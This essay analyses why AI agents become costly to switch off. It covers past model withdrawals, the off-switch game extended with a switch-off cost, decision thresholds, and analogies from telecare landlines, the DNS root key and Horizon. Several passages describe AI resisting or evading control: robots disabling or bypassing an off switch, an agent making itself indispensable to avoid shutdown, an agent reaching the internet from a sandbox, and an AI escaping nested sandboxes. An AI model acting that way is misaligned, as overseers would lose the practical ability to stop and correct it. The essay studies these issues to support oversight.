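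OpenAI had better records of use than almost any other organisation could have, because every conversation ran on its own servers. It could count how often each person used GPT-4o, but it could not tell from those counts who would be content with a substitute. The 0.1 percent figure also leaves out people who missed GPT-4o but would not pay for it, since only subscribers could still choose it. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1 percent is hundreds of thousands of people.

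Depending on a companion differs from needing a model's output for work. The case is still useful because the supplier misjudged its customers' reaction even though it made the decision itself, had the data, and had every reason to keep them happy.

### The three withdrawals compared

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | More than a year on classified networks | Three days | About 15 months |
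| Substitutes | Rival models, not yet running on classified networks | Older Claude models, already running | GPT-5, already running |
| Notice | Six months, later extended | None | None |
| Who ordered the stop | The customer | A government outside the contract | The supplier |
| Who bore the cost | Staff, contractors and Anthropic | Customers and Anthropic | Users, then OpenAI, which had to keep the old model running |
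| Outcome | Removed after about seven months | Restored after 19 days | Restored within days, retired six months later |

A plausible explanation for the differences is that a model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people use it. The Pentagon's rebuilt workflows are an example, since people there had used Claude long enough to build workflows around it. Fable 5, by contrast, had been available for less than a week. If the insurer had adopted its claims agent on 9 June, it would still have employed all 60 handlers on 12 June and could have switched the agent off with very little disruption.

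However, the three cases can't show how much a model's time in use mattered, because almost everything else differed too. Users of Fable 5 could return to an older model that was already running. The Pentagon would have had to install and certify replacements on classified networks even if it had adopted Claude a week before the ban. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model had been in use for about as long as Claude had been on the classified networks when Hegseth banned it. Yet most people in ChatGPT could carry on with GPT-5 the same day. With three cases and at least five differences between them, many explanations fit equally well.

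The durations are also poor measures of difficulty. The Pentagon took roughly as long as Davies allowed, and offices with a later deadline might have taken longer to do the same work. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days because the negotiations and the new safeguard took that long, regardless of how quickly its users adapted. Many of them may have been working normally by the Monday. OpenAI's reversal shows how strongly people objected, but a company can also restore a model because doing so is cheap.

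Those who order a withdrawal do not always bear its consequences. The officials who issued the June directive did not have to rewrite software or apologise to customers. Hegseth's department did bear some of the disruption from its own order, in lost productivity and time spent rebuilding, and it gave itself months to comply. The length of notice may therefore depend partly on who will suffer from the stop. If organisations give themselves more time to remove the tools they need most, long removals will tend to go with deep dependence, even where the work could have been done quickly.

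Comparing offices within the Pentagon would be more informative. They faced the same ban and similar security rules, but had presumably adopted Claude at different times. If offices that had used Claude for a year took longer to replace it than offices that did the same kind of work but had used it for only a month, length of use would be a more convincing explanation. The department would need to know when each office started using Claude, what it used Claude for, and when its work was running acceptably again without it. The contractors' forms mainly covered where Claude was in use and when it would be removed.

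## Deciding to switch off when it is costly

The Pentagon's leaders ordered Claude's removal before they found out how disruptive it would be. Most organisations would consider the disruption first, and it might persuade them to leave a faulty agent running. Even an agent that always stops when ordered would then offer little protection, because nobody would be willing to give the order.

Corrigibility theorists have mostly studied the agent's behavior, such as whether it would obey a shutdown order or try to prevent the shutdown. One of their models, the off-switch game, also includes the person who decides whether to switch the agent off. If using the switch has drawbacks for her, the same model can show how they affect her decision.

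### The definition of corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues set out the original definition in *Corrigibility* (2015). Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, a set of slides for a talk, quotes its four requirements. A corrigible agent must:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers
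- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems

An agent could do all this at a company that depends on it too heavily to switch it off. The slides list "Expensive to turn agent off" among the challenges in designing an off switch, but the mathematics that follows covers the agent's incentives, not that expense.

An agent with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it does better to disable the switch. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make such an agent indifferent to shutdown.

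### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed making the agent uncertain about its goal instead. Their game is between a human and a robot that wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot moves first, and the table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the human.

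| Robot's choice | Human lets it continue | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human who knows U, the value to her of the robot's action, stops the robot when U is below zero. Waiting for her decision is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the values of U the robot thinks possible. This is at least E[U], the value of acting without asking, because she prevents only the bad outcomes. A robot that thinks its action could be either good or bad for her therefore does better to leave her able to switch it off.

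Suppose the robot estimates that U, the value of its action to the human, is +10 with a probability of 80 percent, −5 with 15 percent and −50 with 5 percent. If it acts without asking, the human gets 4.75 on average. If it waits for her decision, she gets 8 on average, because she switches it off whenever U is negative. The off switch is therefore worth the difference, 3.25.

The result depends on how uncertain the robot is about U and how good the human's judgement is. A robot that is certain U is +10 gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and if it thinks she might press the switch by mistake, it does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that people sometimes shouldn't have the switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is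 safer to correct but less useful.

Their calculations for imperfect humans assumed particular patterns of belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends only on five statistics. Thorstad accepts the basic lesson that a request to stop gives an agent evidence of danger, and cites Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) as a challenge to this approach.

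### Adding a cost to the switch

In the game modelled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, pressing the off switch carries no penalty for the human. They mention complications that others might add, such as a penalty for the robot if it disables the switch. The extension below is an illustration, not a result from their paper.

Let c be the switch-off cost, which the human pays whenever she presses the switch. She now stops the robot only when U is below −c, because stopping a smaller harm would cost her more than the harm itself. The switch is worth the improvement over having no switch:

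worth of the switch = E[max(U, −c)] − E[U] = E[max(0, −c − U)]

With the same probabilities as before, the worth of the switch falls as c rises.

| Switch-off cost c | Harms the human stops | Worth of the switch | Mistaken stops the robot can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 and −50 | 3.25 | 41% |
| 2 | −5 and −50 | 2.85 | 30% |
| 8 | −50 only | 2.1 | 15% |
| 30 | −50 only | 1 | 3% |
| 50 | None | 0 | 0% |

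When switching off is costly, moderate harms are the first to go unstopped. If it costs 8, the human would still switch the agent off to prevent the disaster, but she would accept the loss of 5. At the insurer, an agent might slightly underpay every garage. The fault might never be serious enough on any one day to justify a shutdown, so the garages could lose money for years.

The last column shows how cost can weaken the robot's reason to defer. It gives the share of good actions (those worth +10) that the human could stop by mistake before the robot would serve her better by bypassing the switch. When stopping is free, she loses only the 10 she would have gained from each good action she stops. When stopping costs 30, she loses 40 each time, and she benefits less from stopping bad actions. A robot that would defer to a fairly careless human when c is zero might refuse to defer to a careful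 one when c is high, even though its only goal is to serve her interests.

The cost of switching off also limits what the robot can learn from her. In the original game, a robot that she allows to continue can infer that its action is good for her. If stopping it costs her 8, the robot can infer only that the action is no worse than −8. In the example, she lets the robot continue 95 percent of the time, and about 16 percent of the actions she allows are harmful, so the robot would be wrong about those if it took her silence as approval.

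Thorstad argues that an agent that receives an urgent request to stop should become more worried about the consequences of continuing, and that many agents would then prefer to shut down. That is plausible, but it is reassuring only if someone makes the request. If stopping is expensive, people may keep their doubts to themselves, and the agent would then get no warning.

### Stopping an agent on suspicion

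The human in the game knows how harmful the robot's action is, but people who have to stop a real agent often only suspect harm. Suppose the insurer's staff notice some odd payments, and auditors need two days to find out whether the agent is paying false claims. The directors can stop the agent now or leave it running until the auditors finish.

Let p be the probability that the agent is harmful. If it is, stopping it now averts a loss L. If it is sound, stopping it forfeits the benefit B of two days' work. The directors pay the switch-off cost c either way, so on average they gain:

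pL − (1 − p)B − c

This is positive, and stopping is worthwhile, when:

p > (c + B) / (L + B)

If L is $1 million, B is $20,000 and c is $10,000, the directors should stop the agent when the probability of harm exceeds about 3 percent. If c is $400,000, they should wait until the probability exceeds 41 percent. The agent is just as dangerous in the second case, but the directors need much stronger evidence to justify stopping it. If c is $1 million or more, they shouldn't stop it even if they are certain it is harmful, because stopping would cost at least as much as the harm.

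The switch-off cost matters much less when the possible harm, L, is very large. If L were $100 million, a cost of $400,000 would raise the threshold only to about 0.4 percent. Dependence would prevent people from stopping an agent that might cause a catastrophe only if stopping it were itself nearly catastrophic, or if they were badly wrong about one of the numbers.

They may be wrong about p in particular. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may misjudge whether to shut an AI down if it is hard to assess, and may not act on their judgement if they are tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. A manager who dreads a week without the agent might also find reasons to think it harmless. The cost would then enter the formula twice, directly as c and indirectly by lowering the estimate of p.

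Industrial plants avoid some of this by deciding in advance when to shut down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. The paper's definition of a kill switch covers processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event, without requiring proof. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that warning signs can trigger automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns before anyone understands the fault.

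The insurer could choose a threshold for switching the agent off before any alarm, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. But someone would still need the authority to apply that threshold. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

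### When nobody knows the cost

The directors can't calculate their threshold if they don't know c, and undocumented dependence makes c hard to know. Suppose they believe that stopping the agent is equally likely to cost $10,000 or $790,000, depending on whether an important system outside the register needs it. The average is $400,000, so directors who care only about average results should again use a threshold of 41 percent.

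If they put the probability of harm at 20 percent, they should leave the agent running. But half the time this is the wrong decision, because stopping it would cost only $10,000 and would have gained them $174,000 on average. With a complete register, they would know the true cost and could stop the agent only when that cost was low, which makes the register worth $87,000 in this one decision. It might be worth more, because they could also use it to warn people and reduce the disruption.

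The directors could instead telephone every department after the alarm. If this took a day, a harmful agent would have done about half its damage, so knowing the cost would be worth only about $41,000. The directors might also still miss the legal department's script. A record made in advance is more useful partly because they can consult it while they can still prevent much of the harm.

An incomplete register can be misleading as well as unhelpful. Suppose the 40 dependents it lists suggest that stopping the agent would cost $100,000, so the directors would stop it if the probability of harm were above about 12 percent. If the probability is 20 percent but the true cost is $400,000, they would stop the agent and do $216,000 worse on average than if they had left it on. After one such stop, they might overestimate the cost next time and leave a harmful agent running.

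Directors who feared an exceptionally bad outcome might not want to decide by the average result. Their fear wouldn't clearly favour stopping or continuing, since both could end badly. It would favour a limited step that shows something about how damaging a full stop would be, such as pausing the agent for an hour or stopping it in one region. Even an hour's pause would need preparation, because the directors would still have to deal with unfinished claims and duplicate payments.

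### When leaving the agent on is reasonable

Leaving an agent on is the right decision if stopping it would do more harm than letting it run. A hospital might reasonably keep using a scheduling agent that makes occasional mistakes if switching it off meant cancelling a day's operations. Delaying the shutdown to protect patients would not be a failure of control.

But a cost that is real on the day of the alarm can still have been avoidable. Suppose the insurer could have reduced c from $400,000 to $100,000 by keeping enough trained handlers and working software. With a 20 percent probability of harm, it leaves the agent running at the higher cost, but at the lower cost it stops the agent and gains $84,000 on average. Directors who leave the agent on may be making the best choice they have, but only because they or others chose poorly earlier.

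The company's accounts would probably not reveal this mistake. If stopping is so expensive that nobody does it, the accounts show no spending on stops, and the spare handlers appear to have had nothing to do. When the insurer decides how many handlers to keep, it should count the stops it would order if they were cheaper, as well as the ones it expects to be forced to make.

The insurer's decision may also differ from the one that would be best for everyone, because other people bear some of the costs. Suppose the agent may be wrongly refusing genuine claims, and customers bear $700,000 of the $1 million loss and the insurer bears $300,000. If c is $100,000, the insurer's threshold is about 38 percent, but it would be 12 percent if the insurer counted its customers' losses too. An insurer that counts only its own losses would therefore leave the agent running in many cases where its customers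 would be better off if the agent were switched off.

Ignoring outsiders' interests can also lead an operator to stop an agent too soon. If stopping costs $400,000 but garages and customers bear $300,000 of that, an insurer that considers only its own share will stop at 12 percent when 41 percent would be better overall. The officials behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in a similar position, though that doesn't prove they were wrong. Outsiders' interests can therefore be a reason to stop either earlier or later, depending on whether the agent or its absence would harm them more.

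### A delay of two and a half hours at OpenAI

People can take a long time to stop an agent for reasons other than the cost of switching it off. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent reached the public internet from an isolated training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the agent first got a query through, and an employee responded within another three minutes. The company had expected the run to shut down automatically, but it continued until employees stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

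The incident should not be counted as evidence of dependence, because OpenAI was still training the model and few people are likely to have depended on it. Someone had to act because the automatic stop failed, but that does not explain why it took hours. Without knowing what staff did in that time, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from noticing the failure, deciding what to do or carrying out the stop.

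A threshold is of limited use if nobody acts promptly once the evidence passes it. In the insurer's case, a harmful agent loses $500,000 a day, so a delay of two and a half hours would cost about $52,000 if the losses came at a steady rate. OpenAI later paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, a far broader stop than ending one training run.

### An agent that makes itself indispensable

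So far, the switch-off cost has come from people's decisions. An agent might also raise it without interfering with the off switch. The insurer's agent could offer to prepare the reinsurer's weekly totals, write its notes in a form that only it can easily search, and advise the company to cancel the old claims software. Each of these steps might save money, but together they could make the agent too expensive to stop.

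In the off-switch example, the human stops the robot in 20 percent of cases when c is 0, in 5 percent when c is 8, and never when c reaches 50. An agent that wanted to keep running could therefore protect itself about as well by raising c as by disabling the switch. Raising c would also be harder to detect, because an agent trying to become indispensable may look the same as one trying to be useful.

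The kind of robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe would have a reason not to make itself harder to stop. Raising c from 0 to 8 would reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 6.85, so the robot would do it only if the change brought the human more than 1.15 in other ways. This reason comes from the robot's doubt about whether its actions are good, which also gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot that was certain its actions were good would see no loss from raising c, because it would never expect the human to need the switch.

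Whether an indispensable agent counts as corrigible depends on how people read the definition. Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down. An indispensable agent passes if "ability" means having a button that works, but fails if it means being able to shut the agent down in practice, even if the agent became indispensable by accident. Under the second reading, any agent that did its job well enough for a company to reduce its staff might also fail, which would rule out much of the reason for having agents.

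Narrower definitions put more weight on what the agent is trying to do. Thorstad describes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that took over the reinsurer's totals to discourage a shutdown would break the rule against prevention, but one that did so because its manager asked would not, even though stopping it would be just as expensive. Thorstad leaves the preservation requirement out of his own version of the problem, which concerns agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

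Developers could try to remove an agent's motive to make itself indispensable just to keep running. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent learns to do so, while a neutral one chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer run offers. A neutral agent could also still become indispensable as a side effect of doing good work.

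A more modest requirement would be for agents to report dependence. Soares and colleagues already want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or report them to its programmers. An organisation could treat its fallback as one of these measures. The insurer's agent would then have to report that the reinsurer had started using its totals, or that the licence for the old software was about to lapse. It could keep working, but the directors would at least know that it had become harder to stop. It couldn't report dependents it couldn't detect, such as a script that reads its log.

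### An AI that switches itself off

Conitzer explores a way to avoid relying on people's willingness to stop a dangerous AI. Developers would give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. They would place it inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what it can reach. The inner one would be weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could break out and find an off button. A less capable AI would be unable to escape, so it would get on with its work.

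Nobody would have to decide whether to switch off a dangerous AI, so p and c would no longer affect the outcome. But the switch-off would still harm people, possibly without warning. Conitzer describes an AI that works for a long time without managing to escape, while people become extremely dependent on it, perhaps even for their survival. It then finds a way to shut itself down.

People could go back to an earlier, less capable AI if the damage was not too immediate. However, if a widely publicised discovery had shown the AI how to escape, the earlier one might use the same discovery to switch itself off too. People might also restart the AI in a stronger sandbox without finding out why it had escaped, which Conitzer says would make the original safeguard pointless. The more they depended on the AI, the more tempting this would be. Conitzer recommends using puzzles that an AI will either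 solve immediately or never solve, so that an AI capable of switching itself off would do so before people depended on it.

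## Whether switching off gets harder with time

The insurer could have dropped its claims agent in the first week with almost no disruption, but now that 48 of its 60 handlers have left, switching it off for long would be very disruptive. If every agent becomes harder to switch off as it ages, an organisation can delay the point at which stopping one is too disruptive, but can't prevent it. Sociology and economics offer reasons to expect agents to become harder to switch off over time, but the history of older systems is more mixed.

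### Collingridge's dilemma

The sociologist David Collingridge made the classic argument in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know about the harms, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted by the writer Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). In Collingridge's example, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted how much it would pollute the air.

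Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it. Garages that are paid within two hours might object if the insurer switched its agent off, and so might a manager whose bonus depends on the savings.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not really a dilemma. Collingridge himself put little faith in better predictions, but he thought people could escape the dilemma by making decisions they could later reverse or correct. He called such decisions corrigible, a word AI researchers later applied to machines. An insurer that took this advice would not have to foresee its agent's faults, but it would have to pay for a fallback while the agent still seemed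 to work well.

Undocumented dependence makes the late stage worse than Collingridge's argument suggests. In his account, people eventually gain the missing knowledge because harms become visible. An agent's dependents don't become visible in the same way, since people who are getting what they need have no reason to complain. After five years, the insurer might understand its agent's faults well but know less about who depends on it than it did in the first month.

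### Increasing returns and lock-in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched even if a rival would have been better. He modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, an effect called increasing returns.

Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them would value A 10 points above B if neither had any users, and the other half would value B 10 points above A. Each existing user adds one point to a technology's value. While the two have similar numbers of users, everyone picks their favourite. But someone who prefers B will choose A when:

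r × (users of A − users of B) > g

Here r is the value that each user adds and g is the strength of a person's preference. With r at 1 and g at 10, every new user chooses A once it leads by 11 users. If customers arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get that far ahead, and chance decides which. Arthur concluded that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge the winner. Lock-in can be stronger when people try to guess what others will choose.

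An agent can have increasing returns inside a single company. Once the renewals department's agent consults the claims agent, the next department has more reason to connect to the claims agent too. However, a company might find it easy to replace the model that runs its agents and still find it hard to abandon the standard through which they reach other software. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines share them. A railway is similarly tied to its gauge but can still buy locomotives from another manufacturer.

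Arthur's model explains why people keep choosing a technology. It doesn't include the difficulty of removing one, or the possibility that nobody knows who is using it.

### A model of formation and discovery

A simpler model can show how missing records build up. Suppose n undocumented dependents form between one search and the next, and each search finds a share f of all those still hidden. The hidden total eventually settles into a cycle:

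just before a search = n / f

just after a search = n(1 − f) / f

At the insurer, 12 undocumented dependents form each month. It could look for them with a yearly audit or with a short planned outage each month as a drill.

| Search | Share found | Hidden just after | Hidden just before | Average time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 50% | 144 | 288 | 18 months |
| Yearly audit | 90% | 16 | 160 | 7 months |
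| Monthly drill | 30% | 28 | 40 | 3 months |

The total stops growing because an audit that finds a fixed share of hidden dependents finds more of them when more are hidden. When 288 are hidden, a yearly audit that finds half of them finds 144, which is the number that form in a year. Searching more often also matters more here than searching more thoroughly. Even if each audit found 90 percent, 160 dependents would be hidden the day before the next one, because most of them would have formed since the last.

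If the insurer started with no hidden dependents and used the weaker audit, it would have 144 just before the first audit, 216 before the second and 252 before the third. The growth is already slowing, but someone who watched only those years might conclude that the agent was getting steadily harder to stop. Without any searches, the total would reach 720 after five years and keep rising. Loss of control is therefore not inevitable and depends on the rate at which the insurer finds hidden dependents.

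In the model, a search is equally likely to find any dependent, which is too optimistic. An hour-long drill would miss a finance department that uses an agent four times a year. If no drill could find two of the 12 new dependents added each month, 120 of these would accumulate in five years, while the number of other hidden dependents would never exceed 34. The total could also grow faster than searches could reduce it if hidden dependents led to more hidden dependents, as when colleagues copy a script.

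Once the insurer has found a dependent, it can warn the dependent and arrange a substitute, but the dependence doesn't end just because it has been found. Switching the agent off may therefore continue to get harder as the register gets longer.

### Britain's copper telephone network

British telephone companies have been trying to switch off a system without knowing everything that depended on it. In 2017 BT, the largest of them, announced that it would retire its analogue network and move customers to internet-based calls, aiming to finish by the end of 2025. Over several decades, people had connected lift alarms, payment terminals and telecare devices to the old lines. A telecare device is often a pendant that an elderly or disabled person presses after a fall to reach a monitoring centre. The *Telecare National Action Plan* (DHSC and DSIT, 2025), from the government's health and technology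 departments, puts the number of telecare users at about 2 million.

BT paused its switch to digital landlines in late 2023 after several telecare devices stopped working, according to the BBC's *BT scraps digital landline switch deadline*. DHSC and DSIT describe serious incidents across the industry, including a small number of deaths. In some, nobody had correctly identified the customer as a telecare user, and in some the device had a technical problem with its new connection. BT later delayed its deadline by 13 months, to the end of January 2027.

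Different organisations held different parts of the information. More than 600 communications providers knew who their customers were but often didn't know what those customers had plugged in. Councils and telecare companies knew who had an alarm but not necessarily which company supplied the phone line. When BT Group announced the new deadline, only about a quarter of councils and telecare providers had told it which lines had telecare devices.

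Partners in Care and Health's *Digital switchover* reports a survey from a year later, in April and May 2025, in which 98 percent of responding councils were very or fairly confident of managing the change with little disruption. Yet 19 of the 42 that answered a later question still did not know what share of their telecare users they had matched with a phone company. Fewer than half of the eligible councils took part, and the least prepared may have been less likely to reply. The consumer organisation Which? points out that there are also no central figures for people who buy telecare privately.

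BT also used its own call records to look for customers who depended on their landlines. When it resumed compulsory switching in April 2024, it began with customers who had neither used their landline in the past 12 months nor contacted an alarm centre in the past 24, in areas where it had an agreement to share data on vulnerable customers. The agreements mattered because someone who has not needed their alarm pendant for two years may not appear in the call records, even though they still depend on it.

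Progress Lifeline, a telecare provider, runs something close to a monthly drill, using automated calls to ask people to test their alarms. According to DHSC and DSIT, 60 percent responded in recent testing, and 23 percent of those, or about 14 percent of everyone called, reported a problem with their equipment. The company learned nothing about the 40 percent who did not respond, and it can call only people it already knows about.

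BT would probably have needed more time even with a perfect list. Analogue alarms fail more often on digital lines, so someone has to replace or adapt them. The government's *Telecare stakeholder action plan* (2023) noted that equipment and wiring in sheltered housing tend to be older and harder to replace. But BT also had a reason to hurry. The ageing network became harder to keep running every year, because manufacturers had stopped making some of the parts and the engineers who understood it were retiring.

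By 30 November 2026 the companies had moved more than 96 percent of 35.2 million landlines, according to a minister's letter (Jackson, 2026, *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely*). The remaining lines may be the hardest to move. They include about 44,000 older business connections, many in hospitals, prisons and councils (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn UK emergency services and public sector at risk*). James Lilley of Openreach, the BT company that runs the network, warned of old lines in plant rooms and cupboards where "nobody realises what still depends on it". The Fire and Rescue Service began looking six years ago and found more than 5,000 lines. It expects to have moved them all in time, so organisations can reconstruct a missing record if they start early enough.

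Openreach has also prepared a fallback for some of the lines that miss the deadline. *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) describes a temporary emergency service that costs phone companies at least £35 a month per line. The 44,000 business connections can't use it. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that the regulator Ofcom found BT staff could still make mistakes when asking customers about telecare before moving their lines.

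### The internet's root key

Missing records were a clearer cause of delay when engineers tried to replace a key that protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numbers that computers use. Servers called resolvers look up these numbers for users. Many also check digital signatures on the answers, and those signatures all lead back to one root key. If the key changes and a resolver has only the old one, it rejects genuine answers, and its users can't reach websites. In 2017 about 750 million people used resolvers that made these checks, according to *Root KSK rollover postponed* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch national domain.

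ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS, planned to replace the key for the first time on 11 October 2017. The new key was ready, but until that year nobody could tell which keys resolvers had, as ICANN explained in *Root KSK roll delayed*. A protocol completed in April 2017 allowed resolvers to report this, though few programs supported it and engineers didn't expect useful data in time for the replacement.

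According to ICANN, about 4 percent of the roughly 12,000 resolvers that sent data had only the old key. SIDN put the figure at more than 5 percent. Some operators had probably set up their software incorrectly, and one widely used program seemed not to update its key automatically. ICANN announced a postponement two weeks before the planned change.

That 4 percent was about 480 resolvers, but a resolver may serve one office or millions of people, so the count was a poor measure of how many users would lose access. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) attributes the delay to "confusing signals". ICANN spent a year evaluating these signals and changed the key on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports minimal disruption and no sign that significant numbers of users suffered lasting problems. ICANN delayed the change because it had its first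 partial record of who was unprepared and did not yet know how to interpret it, not because of the key's age or the lack of a replacement.

The second change took eight years, although ICANN had planned one every three years. According to slides ICANN presented at NOG.fi, the Finnish network operators' meeting, the change was delayed because Covid stopped the people needed for key ceremonies from travelling. ICANN later abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the hardware holding it was nearing the end of its life, which caused a further delay. Hidden dependents did not contribute to either delay.

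The change went ahead as scheduled on 11 October 2026. ICANN considers it complete but is still assessing reports that some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

Before this second change, more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key, so the share that had not could have been almost as large as the 4 or 5 percent that led ICANN to postpone the first change in 2017. ICANN was probably more willing to proceed because the 2018 change had gone well with a similar pattern of adoption. Most resolvers can also update themselves, accepting a new key after observing it for 30 days. The DNS was older and people relied on it more than ever, but its operators now had experience of changing the key.

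An organisation that regularly stops its agent might gain the same kind of experience. The comparison is imperfect because a resolver works exactly as before once it has the new key, while the insurer's customers would notice if people took over the agent's work.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

British post offices began using an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. It sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was, and prosecutors used its figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Seven years later, branches still use it, and the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu, which runs the system, lasts until March 2027.

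By the time of the court's ruling, branches were no longer using the version of the software that had done the most damage. Fujitsu had replaced that version in 2010 and updated the software again in 2017, and the judge considered the latest version much more reliable. The Post Office therefore had to weigh the remaining risk against the certainty that branches could not trade without some kind of system.

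The Post Office has been slow to switch off Horizon because it had no working replacement. It tried to build one, fell years behind schedule and then decided to buy one instead. Missing records of who depends on Horizon explain little of the delay, since the Post Office has always known which branches use it. Horizon's age may have made replacing it harder, because a new system has to handle all the services that the Post Office has added since 1999. But age would have mattered much less if the Post Office had kept a second system ready.

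None of the three cases isolates the effect of age. The telephone companies lacked both records and replacement equipment, ICANN lacked a reliable record, and the Post Office lacked a replacement. All three are also cases where something went wrong or took too long. Organisations retire many old systems without outsiders noticing, and those retirements seldom become case studies.

### Interchangeable models and cheaper rewriting

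AI agents may be easier to replace than any of these systems. A company can often connect its agent to a rival model within an afternoon, whereas the Post Office could not test a rival to Horizon in its branches that quickly. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, although one contractor had predicted that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

Suppose the insurer keeps 1,000 old claims with answers that its handlers have checked. It runs them through a new model, which disagrees with the checked answers on 3 percent. At 20 minutes each, a handler could review those 30 claims in ten hours. The insurer could repeat this whenever a new model came out, and the amount of work would not depend on how long it had used the old one.

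But the test covers only the decisions, so it would not reveal hidden connections such as the payments program's reliance on the word "Approved". Replacing the model may take an afternoon, while repairing such connections may take several weeks.

Using several suppliers can stop some of these connections from forming. If the insurer sent a random tenth of its claims to a second model every day, the payments program would fail on the first day that the second model worded its notes differently. Someone would fix the program then rather than during an emergency. In the formation-and-discovery model, fewer new hidden dependents would form and others would be discovered sooner. However, the insurer would have to maintain two sets of instructions, and a second model would not help if the directors had to stop the whole agent because criminals had taken over its accounts.

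AI makes rewriting old software faster. In 2025 engineers at Airbnb reported using language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one programming tool to another. They had expected the work to take a year and a half by hand, but finished in six weeks. If results like this extend to large business systems, organisations will be less likely to keep a faulty system just because replacing it would take years.

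Airbnb's task was unusually well suited to AI because the engineers knew which files they had to convert and could run each converted test to check that it worked. BT had no equivalent list of alarms. An AI system might help to list what depends on an agent by searching code and logs for anything that uses the agent's output, but it could not find a garage that has come to rely on being paid within two hours without telling anyone.

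When programming takes less effort, people can also create new dependents faster. Before the second DNS key change, Branscombe (2026) warned in *Key change* that it might cause problems for AI-written code that had set up its own DNS configuration. Such code could add undocumented dependence on DNS, a system much older than the AI that wrote the code.

The insurer might see both effects. Suppose AI tools triple the number of hidden dependents that form each month, from 12 to 36, and raise the share that a monthly drill finds from 30 to 50 percent. The number still hidden would eventually cycle between 36 and 72, up from between 28 and 40, even though the drill finds a larger share. The drill would have to find at least 90 percent to keep the peak from exceeding its earlier level of 40.

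If a government order or a shared security flaw affected every model the insurer could use, it would need the skills its handlers had lost. Neither a second model nor cheaper software would restore those skills.

### Following agents over several years

AI agents are too new for anyone to have studied them as long as telephone networks. To find out whether agents become harder to stop over time, researchers would have to measure how long the same agents take to stop safely, repeatedly over a period of years. Comparing old agents with new ones on a single day could mislead researchers.

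Suppose that of 80 agents, 40 take one day to stop safely and 40 take 30 days, and that these times never change. The average is 15.5 days. If companies retire half of the remaining one-day agents each year and keep all the 30-day agents, 50 agents are left after two years and the average has risen to about 24 days. Researchers who looked only at those 50 would wrongly conclude that agents become harder to stop with age.

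Companies would also need to record when each dependent began using an agent and when somebody discovered that use. The gap between the two dates would show whether companies were discovering dependents as fast as new ones appeared. The average gap would be too low, because it would leave out every dependent that nobody had found.

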